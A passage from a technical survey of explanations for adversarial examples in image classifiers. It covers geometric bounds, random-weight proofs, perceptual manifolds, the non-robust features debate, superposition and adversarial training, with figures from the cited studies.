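The weak point is V. Once the class is about 7.4 million times denser somewhere than an even spread, the bound falls below zero and guarantees nothing. In 3,072 dimensions, that is a very mild concentration. Shafahi and colleagues also derived a bound for pictures with values between 0 and 1, which fill a cube. For L2 perturbations it is

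1 − U · exp(−2πε²)/(2πε)

where U is the highest density of the class in the cube. If a class filled the cube evenly (U = 1), the classifier would mislabel at least 93% of its pictures or have another label within the usual L2 budget of 0.5. Now suppose that the class occupies only half of the range in each of the 3,072 dimensions. U is then 2³⁰⁷², and the bound guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 18.4. Two random points in the cube are about 22.6 apart, so a perturbation of that size would replace the picture rather than alter it. Photographs, in which neighbouring pixels mostly resemble each other, are surely more concentrated than this. For the L-infinity budget of 8/255, the formula guarantees nothing even if the pictures fill the cube evenly.

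Shafahi and colleagues tested the effect of dimension separately from that of the data distribution. They enlarged the MNIST digits by turning each pixel into a block of identical pixels, and ordinarily trained classifiers became much easier to fool. They proved, however, that the limit on the best possible classifier's robustness grows in proportion to the picture. Doubling a digit's width doubles both its L2 length and the length of the perturbation needed to fool every classifier. They then compared enlarged digits of 3,136 values with CIFAR-10 pictures of 3,072 values. Classifiers for CIFAR-10 were far more fragile, with or without adversarial training, which the researchers attributed at least partly to the greater variety of the pictures. They called the question in their title ill-posed, because every classification problem has some limit on robustness, which depends on the data, the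 strength of the attacker and the norm. Nobody can calculate the limit for real photographs, because the exact distribution of images is unknown.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed more realistically that a smooth function, the generator, turns d normally distributed random numbers into a picture, and that moving those numbers by a distance t moves the picture by at most Lt. If no label covers more than half of the pictures, the share of pictures that lie within η of a different label is at least 1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/2L²). For η = 2L, the share is at least 83%. Fawzi and colleagues scale the pictures to a typical length of about √d. If L = 1, a perturbation of 2L is about 20% of that length when d is 100, and 2% when d is 10,000.

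They then trained a generator with d = 100 on CIFAR-10 and estimated L from it. Their bound implies that, for any classifier, a perturbation of at most 10% of the picture's L2 norm changes the label of at least a quarter of the pictures. For a mid-grey picture, that is a perturbation of 2.8, over five times the usual budget. The networks they attacked were far more vulnerable than the bound requires. The corresponding figure was 0.02% for an ordinary wide residual network and 0.2% for an adversarially trained one. If the estimate is roughly right, ordinary networks fail at about a five-hundredth of the distance at which the geometry makes failure unavoidable, so the bound cannot explain their failures.

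Bounds of this kind hold for every function from pictures to labels, including the one that a person computes. Fawzi and colleagues accepted that either small perturbations also change people's answers, or natural images do not come from a smooth generator with very many dimensions. The second alternative is easier to believe at the usual perturbation budgets, which researchers chose so that the true label should stay the same. If people do withstand perturbations of a given size, then a classifier that withstands them exists, and no correct theorem about all classifiers can rule out a network that matches it.

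The theorems also do not fully explain adversarial examples, because they show that most pictures lie close to a boundary but not that the classifier is wrong on the other side. If a small change leads both people and the network to relabel an ambiguous animal from cat to dog, the changed picture is not an adversarial example in the sense used here. Fawzi and colleagues noted that they had bounded the length of the perturbation but not its visibility, which is much harder to quantify.

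In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), Gilmer and colleagues trained networks on a task in which the data distribution is known exactly: telling points on a high-dimensional unit sphere from points on a larger concentric sphere. The networks had adversarial examples near most points, although a simple rule classifies every point correctly. If the outer sphere has a radius of 1.3, for example, the rule measures the length of the input and puts the boundary at 1.15, which is 0.15 away from every point.

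Here, even rare errors can lie close to many correctly classified points. If a network in 3,072 dimensions errs on one in a million points of the inner sphere, the same inequality implies that at least half of the sphere lies within about 0.09 of an error. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) distinguishes results of this type, in which adversarial examples follow from ordinary test error, from bounds that apply to every classifier. The first type more plausibly explains real networks, since they do make errors, but how far it applies in practice again depends on how photographs are distributed.

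### Networks with random weights

Another group of proofs assumes nothing about how images are distributed. These proofs concern networks whose weights are random, as they are before training. The simplest such network is a single random weight vector w. Its score for a picture x is typically about as large as ‖x‖ times the size of one weight, while ‖w‖ is about √n times that size. By the distance formula above, the boundary is therefore about ‖x‖/√n away. For a picture with n = 3,072 values, that is about 1/55 of ‖x‖.

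Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, trace the extension of this result to deeper networks. A proof from 2020 covered fully connected networks whose layers become narrower, and later work removed the condition on width. Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, apply the same weights at every position, which makes them harder to analyse. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) showed that they have adversarial examples too, but did not establish the smallest possible distance or give a way to find them. Daniely and Mehalel proved that a single gradient step finds one, flipping the network's label for a given input with probability at least 95% over the random weights. If most of the input's values are not close to zero, the step's length is of the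 order of ‖x‖/√n, which is essentially the shortest possible.

The core of the proof is a rigorous version of the linear explanation. Daniely and Mehalel show that three things hold with high probability: the network's output is at most some constant a in size; the gradient at the input has a length of at least C; and within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient changes by at most C/3. Anyone who follows the gradient downhill for that distance therefore descends at a slope of at least 2C/3. The output falls by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3, which is more than a, so its sign changes. (A negative output calls for the same walk uphill.)

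Not all real classifiers meet the theorem's conditions. It covers classifiers with two classes, a fixed number of layers and smooth activation functions, which excludes the common ReLU. It also requires the number of channels at each position to be at least a constant times the logarithm of the number of positions. This requirement applies to the input as well, but a colour picture has only three channels.

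These results may not carry over to trained networks. A random network has not learned any categories, so its labels are arbitrary. The "most" in the title refers to random draws of the weights, and training moves the weights to values that a random draw would practically never produce. The 2025 paper mentions proofs for trained networks with two layers, but adversarially trained deep networks keep much of their accuracy under attack, so some settings of the weights are far more robust than others. The random-weight results do show that fragility is present before training begins, so training does not need to create it, and ordinary training may just fail to remove it.

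### Perceptual manifolds

In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues proposed that the dimension that matters belongs neither to the image space nor to the photographs, but to the set of inputs that a network accepts. They define the perceptual manifold of a class c as the set of all pictures to which the network assigns that class with high confidence:

{x ∈ [0, 1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > 0.9}

D is the number of values in an image. Goodfellow and colleagues had already found that the set of images a network assigns to a class can include many meaningless ones. When they gave a CIFAR-10 network pure noise, it assigned some class a probability above one half in 93.4% of cases.

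To sample the set, Salvatore and colleagues start from an image of uniform random noise. They repeatedly change it in the direction that raises the log-probability of the class, clip the values to between 0 and 1, and stop when the confidence exceeds 0.9. They estimate the dimension of the resulting collection of images in two ways.

The participation ratio is (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the variances of the samples along their principal directions. If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k. If they vary in only three directions, and one has ten times the variance of each of the other two, the ratio is only about 1.4.

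The two-nearest-neighbour method estimates the dimension of a set from the distances between each sample and its two nearest neighbours. In a set of dimension d, half of the samples have a ratio of second to first distance below 2^(1/d). That median is 2 on a line, 1.035 in 20 dimensions and 1.0014 in 500. The number of samples the method needs grows exponentially with d, so its high estimates are only lower bounds.

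| Pictures | Values per picture | Participation ratio | Two-nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | 3,072 | about 10 | about 20 |
| Standard WideResNet-28-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 150 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat" | 3,072 | 2,650 | at least 412 |
| Photographs of scenes | 150,528 | about 20 | about 45 |
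| CLIP, scene descriptions | 150,528 | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 |

Results from CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions instead of sorting them into fixed classes, suggest that the effect is not limited to ordinary classifiers. Salvatore and colleagues replaced the confidence threshold with a similarity of at least 0.6 between picture and text. The set of images that met this threshold had as many dimensions for a string of random letters as for a description of a bedroom, and the samples for both looked like static. But photographs typically score only about 0.3 against a simple description, so the threshold excludes the pictures that CLIP is meant to recognise.

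Salvatore and colleagues call the gap between networks and photographs "exponential misalignment", because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. To connect it with fragility, they model the manifold as an ellipsoid of dimension d at a random place in the cube. The expected squared distance from a random picture to it is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. Each dimension that the ellipsoid lacks contributes 1/6, the average squared difference between two random values from 0 to 1. For D = 3,072 and d = 10, the squared distance is about 510, nearly the same as between two random pictures. For an ellipsoid of full dimension with radii between 6 and 30, Salvatore and colleagues give about 50, although their formula yields about 11.

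Either number is small beside 510, but the distances in this model are still larger than the usual perturbation budgets. A squared distance of 11 means an L2 length of 3.3, while the longest perturbation within 8/255 has a length of 1.74. The distance in this formula also depends as much on the set's size as on its dimension. A full-dimensional ball of radius 1 has a squared distance of about 467, only slightly less than that of a ten-dimensional set.

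The main evidence comes from 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% upwards. As robust accuracy increased, the perceptual manifolds had lower dimension and the sampling had to travel further from the initial noise. Distances measured from real photographs also increased. ImageNet networks showed the same trend, with a participation ratio above 130,000 for a standard ResNet-50. A few samples from the most robust CIFAR-10 networks looked like the right animal. One network, with a robust accuracy of 71.07%, produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer from manifolds with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. The resemblance is limited, because the principal directions of these manifolds match those of photographs only slightly better than chance.

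### Does the dimension cause the fragility?

Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks cannot become robust until their perceptual manifolds have about as few dimensions as human concepts. This seems too strong as a rule about partial robustness, because one of their own networks reaches a robust accuracy of 43.21%, more than half the current record of 73.71%, with almost no reduction in the dimension of its manifold for frogs. That manifold has a participation ratio of 3,016, compared with about 3,060 for a network with no robustness.

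The correlation could also arise because robustness lowers the measured dimension, even if the dimension does nothing to cause robustness. Every perceptual manifold defined in this way has all 3,072 dimensions. A network's confidence changes continuously, so if it exceeds 0.9 for one picture, it also exceeds 0.9 in a small ball around that picture, and a ball extends in every direction. The estimates measure how widely the samples spread, which depends on the sampling. In a fragile network, a tiny change to the noise is enough to reach 0.9, so the samples remain almost pure noise. A million pictures of pure noise would have an estimated participation ratio of about 3,063. In a robust network, confidence rises more slowly, so the search has to travel further, and different starting points acquire common structure on the way, which would lower the estimate.

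Standard networks are often at least 95% confident about test pictures they label correctly, but robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident. A confidence threshold of 0.9 therefore includes most ordinary cat pictures for a standard network but excludes most of them for a robust one.

An experiment could separate these possibilities by shrinking a network's perceptual manifolds without adversarial training and then measuring its robust accuracy. Salvatore and colleagues stress that none of the 18 networks had been trained to have low-dimensional manifolds, which makes the correlation more interesting but also means that they observed the dimension without manipulating it. The RBF networks of Goodfellow and colleagues are a partial test. These networks assigned no noise picture a probability above one half, so the set of inputs they accept with confidence is small. Adversarial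 perturbations still caused errors on 55.4% of digits, though with an average confidence of only 1.2%. Keeping the confident regions far apart therefore does not prevent an attack, because the attack needs only a wrong label.

The comparison with people is also difficult because Salvatore and colleagues sampled anything the network would accept as a cat, but used only photographs of cats to represent what people accept. People also accept drawings, cartoons and photographs covered in static, and static varies independently in all 3,072 dimensions. Suppose that photographs vary equally in ten directions, giving each pixel value a standard deviation of 0.25. Adding static with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises the participation ratio only from 10 to about 13, but the two-nearest-neighbour estimate should rise steeply.

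The participation ratio also grows when the cats are fainter and the static is stronger. If the contrast of the photographs is halved and the static has a standard deviation of 0.25, the ratio is about 230, close to that of the most robust networks. It would take an experiment to find out whether people would still confidently see a cat in such a small picture. A fair comparison would show people the same noise the networks started from and change it until they saw a cat. The figure of 10 is probably too low for human perception, but the true figure would have to be hundreds of times higher to match a standard network.

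## Explanations from the features that networks learn

Geometric explanations cover the position of a network's decision boundary and the number of dimensions in a picture, but not the patterns the network has learned. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that these patterns make networks vulnerable. According to the paper, ordinary pictures contain patterns that predict the label, on new pictures as well as in the training set, but are so faint that a small perturbation can reverse them. Training rewards a network for correct labels whether it gets them from a cat's ears or from a texture that nobody can see, so an ordinary network uses both. An attack reverses the faint patterns.

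### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled so that its mean over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is ρ-useful if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, with ρ > 0

where E is the average over the data. The product is positive whenever the feature's sign agrees with the label. A useful feature is also γ-robustly useful if the agreement survives the worst allowed perturbation δ of each picture:

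E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, with γ > 0

A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary pictures, but its worst-case average is below zero.

Suppose that photographs of cats are 50 brightness steps lighter than mid-grey and photographs of dogs are 50 steps darker, and that every cat photograph also contains a checkerboard pattern two steps strong, which is reversed in every dog photograph. After scaling, both features equal +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, so both have a usefulness of 1, the highest possible. An attacker who can change each pixel value by eight steps can shift the brightness feature by 8/50 = 0.16, which reduces its value for a cat from 1 to 0.84, and the checkerboard feature by 8/2 = 4, which reduces its value from 1 to −3. A loss that depends only on how well features agree with the labels does not favor brightness over the checkerboard.

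Sometimes the fragile feature is even the better one. Ilyas and colleagues analyse two classes that are normally distributed around opposite means, where the most accurate classifier weights each direction by its mean divided by its variance. Let the means be ±1 with a standard deviation of 1 in one direction, and ±0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.01 in another. The weights are then 1 and 1,000. The wide direction alone would give 84% accuracy, and the narrow one gives practically 100%, but a shift of 0.2 along the narrow direction turns a typical score of 101 into −99. This is a case in which a tilted boundary, of the kind Tanay and Griffin described, improves clean accuracy. (Tsipras and colleagues had proved for a similar model that robustness can cost accuracy.)

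### Removing the non-robust features from a data set

If fragile patterns in the data make networks fragile, ordinary training on data without them should produce a fairly robust network. Nobody can list the patterns in a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to select which ones to keep. For each CIFAR-10 training picture x, they recorded the activations g(x) in the network's last layer before the scores. They then took another training picture at random, changed it over 1,000 gradient steps until its activations were close to g(x), and gave the result x's label. The patterns left over from the random starting picture are unrelated to that label on average, so the only useful patterns in the new data should be those the robust network uses.

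They trained a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way and tested it on the original test set. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network's activations.

| Training pictures | Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
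| Rebuilt from a robust network's activations | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Rebuilt from an ordinary network's activations | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The networks in the last two rows learned by the same method, but only one has any robustness. The result also held when the new network had a different architecture from the one that supplied the activations. Ilyas and colleagues attacked the new network with up to 2,500 steps of PGD and with Carlini and Wagner's loss, and its accuracy at the smaller budget levelled off at about 48%. AutoAttack did not exist yet, so the true accuracy may be somewhat lower.

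The new network is still far less robust than the one that guided the rebuilding. Part of the gap arises because rebuilt pictures differ from real ones. When the new network was tested on rebuilt pictures instead, its robust accuracy was 62.49% at a budget of 0.25. The experiment shows that training pictures can transfer robustness from one network to another, but the robustness originally came from adversarial training, so the method still depends on it.

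### Learning from pictures that look mislabelled

The more surprising experiment keeps only the non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network and then altered every training picture in three steps:

1. They chose a wrong class t for the picture, either at random or by a fixed rule that moves each class to the next one on the list, so that birds become cats, for example.
2. They ran 100 steps of PGD to make the network assign the picture to t, within an L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10.
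3. They labelled the altered picture t.

To a person, the altered training set looks mislabeled, since it consists of pictures of birds labeled "cat". Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network only on this set and tested it on ordinary, correctly labeled pictures.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
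| Altered towards the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The CIFAR-10 results are easier to interpret than the Restricted ImageNet results. Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. Restricted ImageNet merges 203 ImageNet classes into nine groups of animals, but 118 of those classes are dogs, so a network that labeled every image "dog" would score about 58%.

The 43.7% is the most telling figure because, with the fixed rule, everything a person can see in the training pictures is paired with the wrong label. A network that learned from visible shapes would call real birds cats and score close to zero. The new network gave the true label for 43.7% of test pictures and the shifted label for only 16.2%. When Ilyas and colleagues computed the perturbations on a robust network instead, the network trained on those pictures gave the true label for 5.8% and the shifted label for 65.5%. Small perturbations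 can't change a robust network's answers much, so these pictures contained few faint patterns to learn from.

The new network could score 43.7% on real pictures only if a perturbation towards "cat" contained something that real cats have too. Suppose instead that adversarial examples were mere errors, and that the original network had given a large weight to some pattern by accident, because of a quirk in its training pictures. PGD would exploit that pattern, and the new network would learn to associate it with "cat", but it would fail on real pictures because the pattern has nothing to do with real cats. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2019) uses this contrast to distinguish between two possibilities, that perturbations exploit meaningless sensitivities or that they reverse patterns that help with ordinary pictures. Overfitting to the test set is an unlikely explanation,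 since the new network also scored 44% on CIFAR-10.1, a separate test set that other researchers had collected.

### Why perturbations transfer

If two networks rely on the same fragile patterns, adversarial examples should transfer between them even when they have no training images in common, as Szegedy and colleagues found. The patterns are typical of the kind of picture, so two separate samples will both contain them, and reversing them misleads both networks.

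To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on pictures that they had altered towards the next class using a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network. The architectures that did better on ordinary test pictures after this training were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples after ordinary training. With only five architectures, the correlation is weak evidence, and the architectures may resemble the ResNet-50 in other ways that matter. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation also predicts transfer, but it doesn't explain why different networks should learn similar weights. Ilyas and colleagues' explanation is that networks learn the same patterns because those patterns predict the label.

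### The 2019 discussion

In August 2019, the online journal Distill published *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), which collects comments on the paper and replies from its researchers.

The altered pictures might have contained faint traces of robust features. If labels are random, even a tiny push towards "cat" in a plainly visible property, such as colour, creates a slight correlation that a new network could learn. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this with a linear classifier restricted to provably robust features. Trained on the pictures with random target classes, it scored 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set, so part of the 63.3% may have come from robust features. Trained on the pictures with the fixed rule, it scored 6.81%, below chance. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had built the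 fixed-rule version to guard against this, and Goh agreed that it provides stronger evidence.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the pictures are unperturbed. He trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, used it to label the training pictures, and removed every picture it had labelled correctly. A new network trained on the remaining 18,768 errors reached 49.7% accuracy on the real test set. In another experiment, he had a digit classifier label pictures of clothing as digits, and a new network trained on these pictures and labels classified 91.04% of real digits correctly. Wallace concluded that such training sets leak information about the network that produced the labels, and that this also happens in the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues.

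Engstrom and colleagues accepted most of this description. A moderately good network might call a horse on grass a frog because frogs often have green backgrounds, and a new network trained on that wrong label then learns a real correlation. They argued that the first network passes features to the new one, and that these features could not help with real pictures unless they were useful. In Wallace's experiment, the labels depend on the first network's answers and so carry information themselves. Under the fixed rule, however, the label depends only on the true class, so any useful information from the first network has to be in the perturbation.

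The most serious objection came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, who constructed adversarial examples that behave like mere errors. He trained a target network and ten others of the same design from different random starts. Each step of his attack pushes the target towards the wrong class while pushing the other ten towards the true class, so it avoids any pattern that the networks share. He then checked whether a freshly trained network gave the same wrong label, and repeated the experiment of training on altered pictures with the fixed rule:

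| Attack at 8/255 | Fools the target | Fools a fresh network | Trained on altered pictures: true labels | Trained on altered pictures: shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran's perturbations fool the target almost every time, but they do not transfer, and a new network learns nothing useful from them. The same network therefore has both kinds of adversarial example, and the attack method determines which kind one finds. The PGD row also qualifies the original result, because in this replication the new network followed the visible shapes more often than the faint patterns. Its 23.7% score on the faint patterns is still far above the near-zero score it would get from shapes alone. With an L2 budget of 2.5, it followed the faint patterns slightly more often than the shapes, by 33.2% to 27.3%.

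Nakkiran also gave an example in which the data contain no fragile patterns. The pictures are all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a linear rule could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel value. A ResNet-18 trained to fit 99.9% of its training labels, including the wrong ones, changed its answer on almost every test picture after a change of 0.01. When Nakkiran stopped the training after one pass through the data, the network was robust. To fit the wrong labels, the network had to give different answers to nearly identical pictures.

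Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had meant only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so fixing a network's errors will not remove the problem. This claim is much weaker than the title of their original paper, but it is what the experiments support. Engstrom and colleagues also pointed out that Nakkiran's results strengthen their account of transfer, since the perturbations from which a new network learned nothing were the ones that failed to transfer.

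The formal definition is easier to criticize than the experiments. Nakkiran called it vacuous because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all ordinary data. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) describes how to build such a counterpart by summing a robust feature that predicts the label and a fragile pattern that is unrelated to it. The sum predicts the label, but an attacker can reverse it by changing the fragile pattern. Engstrom and colleagues conceded that their definition allows such features, but noted that these features can't explain their experimental result. An attack on one would change only the fragile pattern, so a network trained on the altered pictures would not reach the observed 43.7% accuracy on real ones.

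Other participants regarded adversarial attacks as a special case of distribution shift, in which networks fail on data that differ from their training data. They argued that networks rely on superficial patterns, that any change of conditions can disturb those patterns, and that an attack is the worst such change. They cited networks that correctly labelled about 50% of ImageNet pictures after a filter had removed everything except fine detail, so that the pictures looked plain grey to people. Engstrom and colleagues welcomed this as further evidence that networks use patterns people cannot see. They agreed that researchers should study more than small perturbations, but noted that most of the field had blamed sensitivity to noise on defects that better models would lack. The distribution-shift view fits the experiments well, but it explains why attacks transfer between networks only if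 separate networks rely on the same patterns.

### Later doubts about usefulness

In a 2023 paper cited in *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Li and colleagues argue that non-robust features are shortcuts, useful only when a network learns from labels. If they are right, whether a feature is "useful" in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues depends more on the labelling task than on pictures in general. The 43.7% result would still stand, because it concerns only supervised classification. But the argument bears on whether non-robust features are real properties of things or artefacts, a question that *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) raises for philosophers.

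*Natural Jammers* (October 2026) argues that non-robust features can cause errors even without an attacker. Zhang and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on the 50,000 unaltered ImageNet validation pictures. The ordinary network alone was right on 5,002 pictures, and the robust network alone on 2,140. They attribute the ordinary network's errors on those 2,140 pictures to fine patterns that contradict the visible content, which they call natural jammers. When they filtered out fine detail, the ordinary network labelled up to 31.8% of these pictures correctly. When they transplanted the fine detail into pictures that both networks had labelled correctly, the wrong label carried over in only 0.17% of cases. Zhang and colleagues infer that a jammer causes errors only in combination with the picture it occurs in.

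We should expect some such cases from the definition of usefulness. For example, a feature that always equals +1 or −1 and has a usefulness of 0.4 agrees with the label 70% of the time and contradicts it 30% of the time. It is less certain that jammers explain the 2,140 failures. Zhang and colleagues did not compare two ordinary networks, which would also disagree on some pictures. They also selected pictures that the ordinary network had got wrong, so its accuracy on them started at 0% and any change to the pictures could only raise it. Cropping 2% of each picture's edge removed 738 pictures from the set of 2,140 and added 873 others. They take this as evidence that jamming moves from picture to picture under small changes, but borderline pictures would show the same turnover.

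### Superposition

Another explanation comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a network's internal numbers represent. Researchers in this field often assume that a layer's activations are a sum of directions, one for each feature, each multiplied by its feature's strength. A layer with n dimensions can fit only n perpendicular directions, but it can store more than n features if their directions overlap a little. This arrangement, called superposition, works well as long as few features are active at once. The overlap causes interference, in which activating feature i with strength aᵢ also appears to activate feature j, by aᵢ times the overlap of their directions. Networks can suppress small amounts of interference with a negative bias, a constant that keeps a feature switched off until its input is large enough.

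Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that attacks exploit this interference and that it may be the main cause of adversarial examples. Suppose 100 features share 20 dimensions, as in their toy model. The overlaps between features must have a typical size of at least 0.2. If an attacker changes each of 99 features by 0.05, with signs chosen to suit the overlaps, the remaining feature appears to change by 99 × 0.05 × 0.2 ≈ 1, although the whole change has a length of only 0.05 × √99 ≈ 0.5. With random signs, the effect would be about 0.1. As in the linear explanation, many small changes add up to a large one, but here the changes are to features rather than pixels.

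The toy model is trained to compress 100 inputs into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 versions, varying how often each input was active. When inputs were active less often, the model stored more features per dimension and was easier to attack. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Arora et al., 2026) reports that vulnerability increased more than threefold. Adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension, and the average interference in a robust model was about half that in an ordinary one. Even in this toy model, the amount of superposition does not fully explain vulnerability. Vulnerability dipped when features shared dimensions in opposite pairs, and adversarially trained models were often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict.

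In real networks, nobody can yet measure superposition directly or change it at will. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few active features at a time, and assumed that more superposition makes this harder. Among ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, more robust networks had lower reconstruction error. Gorton and Lewis could think of no explanation other than reduced superposition, but Ilyas and colleagues' account could also explain the result. A network that has learned to ignore fragile patterns has fewer features to store, so its activations would be easier to reconstruct even if superposition had never made it fragile. Gorton and Lewis also counted active features in the last stage. PGD raised the count from 126 to 351, as they had predicted, but the fast gradient sign method raised it only to 128.

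*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which introduced the toy model and the link to adversarial examples, makes no firm claim about how much superposition matters in practice. Arora et al. note that the formula for the attack does not show that superposition causes the vulnerability. According to *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), it is still unknown whether networks suppress interference or use it.

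### Predictions that separate the accounts

The clearest way to test whether adversarial examples come from learned features or from geometry is to train a new classifier on the altered pictures, labelled with the classes they were altered towards. Concentration of measure and the proofs for random weights imply that a decision boundary lies nearby, but give no reason to expect a perturbation towards "cat" to resemble anything in real cats. A classifier trained on PGD perturbations learns to recognise unaltered pictures, but one trained on Nakkiran's perturbations does not, so useful features explain some adversarial examples but not others.

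The rebuilt data set is evidence that high dimension alone does not make a classifier vulnerable. All the test pictures had 3,072 values, but robust accuracy at the larger budget was 0% or 21.85%, depending on the training pictures. Shafahi and colleagues' enlarged digits support dimension as a cause, because enlargement adds no new pattern that predicts the digit. However, their comparison of digits with CIFAR-10 pictures suggests that the content of the pictures matters more than dimension.

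The accounts also make different predictions about transfer. A weakness that comes from random weights or from fitting wrong labels should mostly be specific to one network, while one that comes from useful features should be shared by networks trained on the same task. Superposition predicts transfer only if separate networks pack their features in similar ways, and *Toy Models of Superposition* claims only that superposition could arguably predict it.

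Superposition and non-robust features are harder to tell apart, because both can make the same network vulnerable. The checkerboard in the example above would be fragile even if it had a dimension to itself, so if Ilyas and colleagues are right, a network without superposition should still be vulnerable. Nakkiran's black and white pictures are hard to explain by superposition alone, since the task needs only one feature, although a network that memorises wrong labels may store many more. The decisive experiment would reduce the overlap between features in a real image classifier without changing its training data or training it against attacks. If robust accuracy stayed near zero, superposition could not be the main cause. Gorton and Lewis had no method for reducing the overlap in this way.

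## Training robust classifiers and what it requires

Adversarial training, the most successful defence, works whichever of these explanations is right. It attacks the network throughout training and adjusts the weights so that the attacks fail more often. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gave the method the form that most later work follows.

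### A minimum over a maximum

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside the average:

minimise over θ: E[max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)], with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

If this average is close to zero, almost no picture has an allowed perturbation with a high loss. Any attack within the budget, including one that nobody has invented yet, will therefore fail on almost every picture. Earlier defences mostly targeted particular attacks.

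The inner maximisation is the attack. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from a random start for seven steps of two brightness levels each, changing no pixel value by more than eight levels in total. The outer minimisation is an ordinary training step on the perturbed pictures. Each time a picture comes up again, the attack starts afresh, because the weights have changed and the old perturbation may no longer be harmful.

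This procedure might not lower the worst-case loss, because a change of weights that reduces the loss on one perturbation could raise it on another. Danskin's theorem shows that if the loss is continuously differentiable, the gradient of the maximum loss is the gradient at a perturbation that attains the maximum. The loss is already at its maximum there, so small adjustments to δ add nothing to first order. Real networks don't satisfy the theorem's conditions, since their activation functions have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues nevertheless observed that the loss on perturbed pictures fell steadily during training.

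They also checked whether PGD gets stuck at poor maxima. From 100,000 random starts around the same image, the search ended at many different perturbations, nearly at right angles to each other but with almost equal losses. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. This was nearly right for their own network, which kept 45.8% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, less than two points above the 44.04% later measured with AutoAttack on a released version.

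Adversarial training can fail if the inner attack is too weak. Networks trained against the fast gradient sign method at this budget learned to resist the narrow set of perturbations it produces but had no robustness against PGD. Training can also fail if the network is too small. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small digit classifiers against PGD, the networks gave every picture the same label, although networks of the same size learned the task well from unaltered pictures. A straight line that separates two sets of points may still cut through the boxes of allowed perturbations around them. A boundary that avoids all the boxes has to bend more, which takes a larger network.

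The attack makes training take much more compute. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) measures this compute in forward passes, meaning single runs of the network on a batch of pictures. An ordinary training step takes the equivalent of about three, one for the forward pass and two for the backward pass. A PGD step takes about two, because it needs a gradient for the picture but not for the weights. Ten steps therefore take 20, and one more pass gives the network's answers on the unaltered pictures. The weight update takes another six, because the usual loss (TRADES) compares the answers on the clean and perturbed pictures, so the network has to process both. The total is 27, nine times as much as ordinary training. By the same count, Mądry and colleagues' seven steps with a plain loss take 17, nearly six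 times as much.

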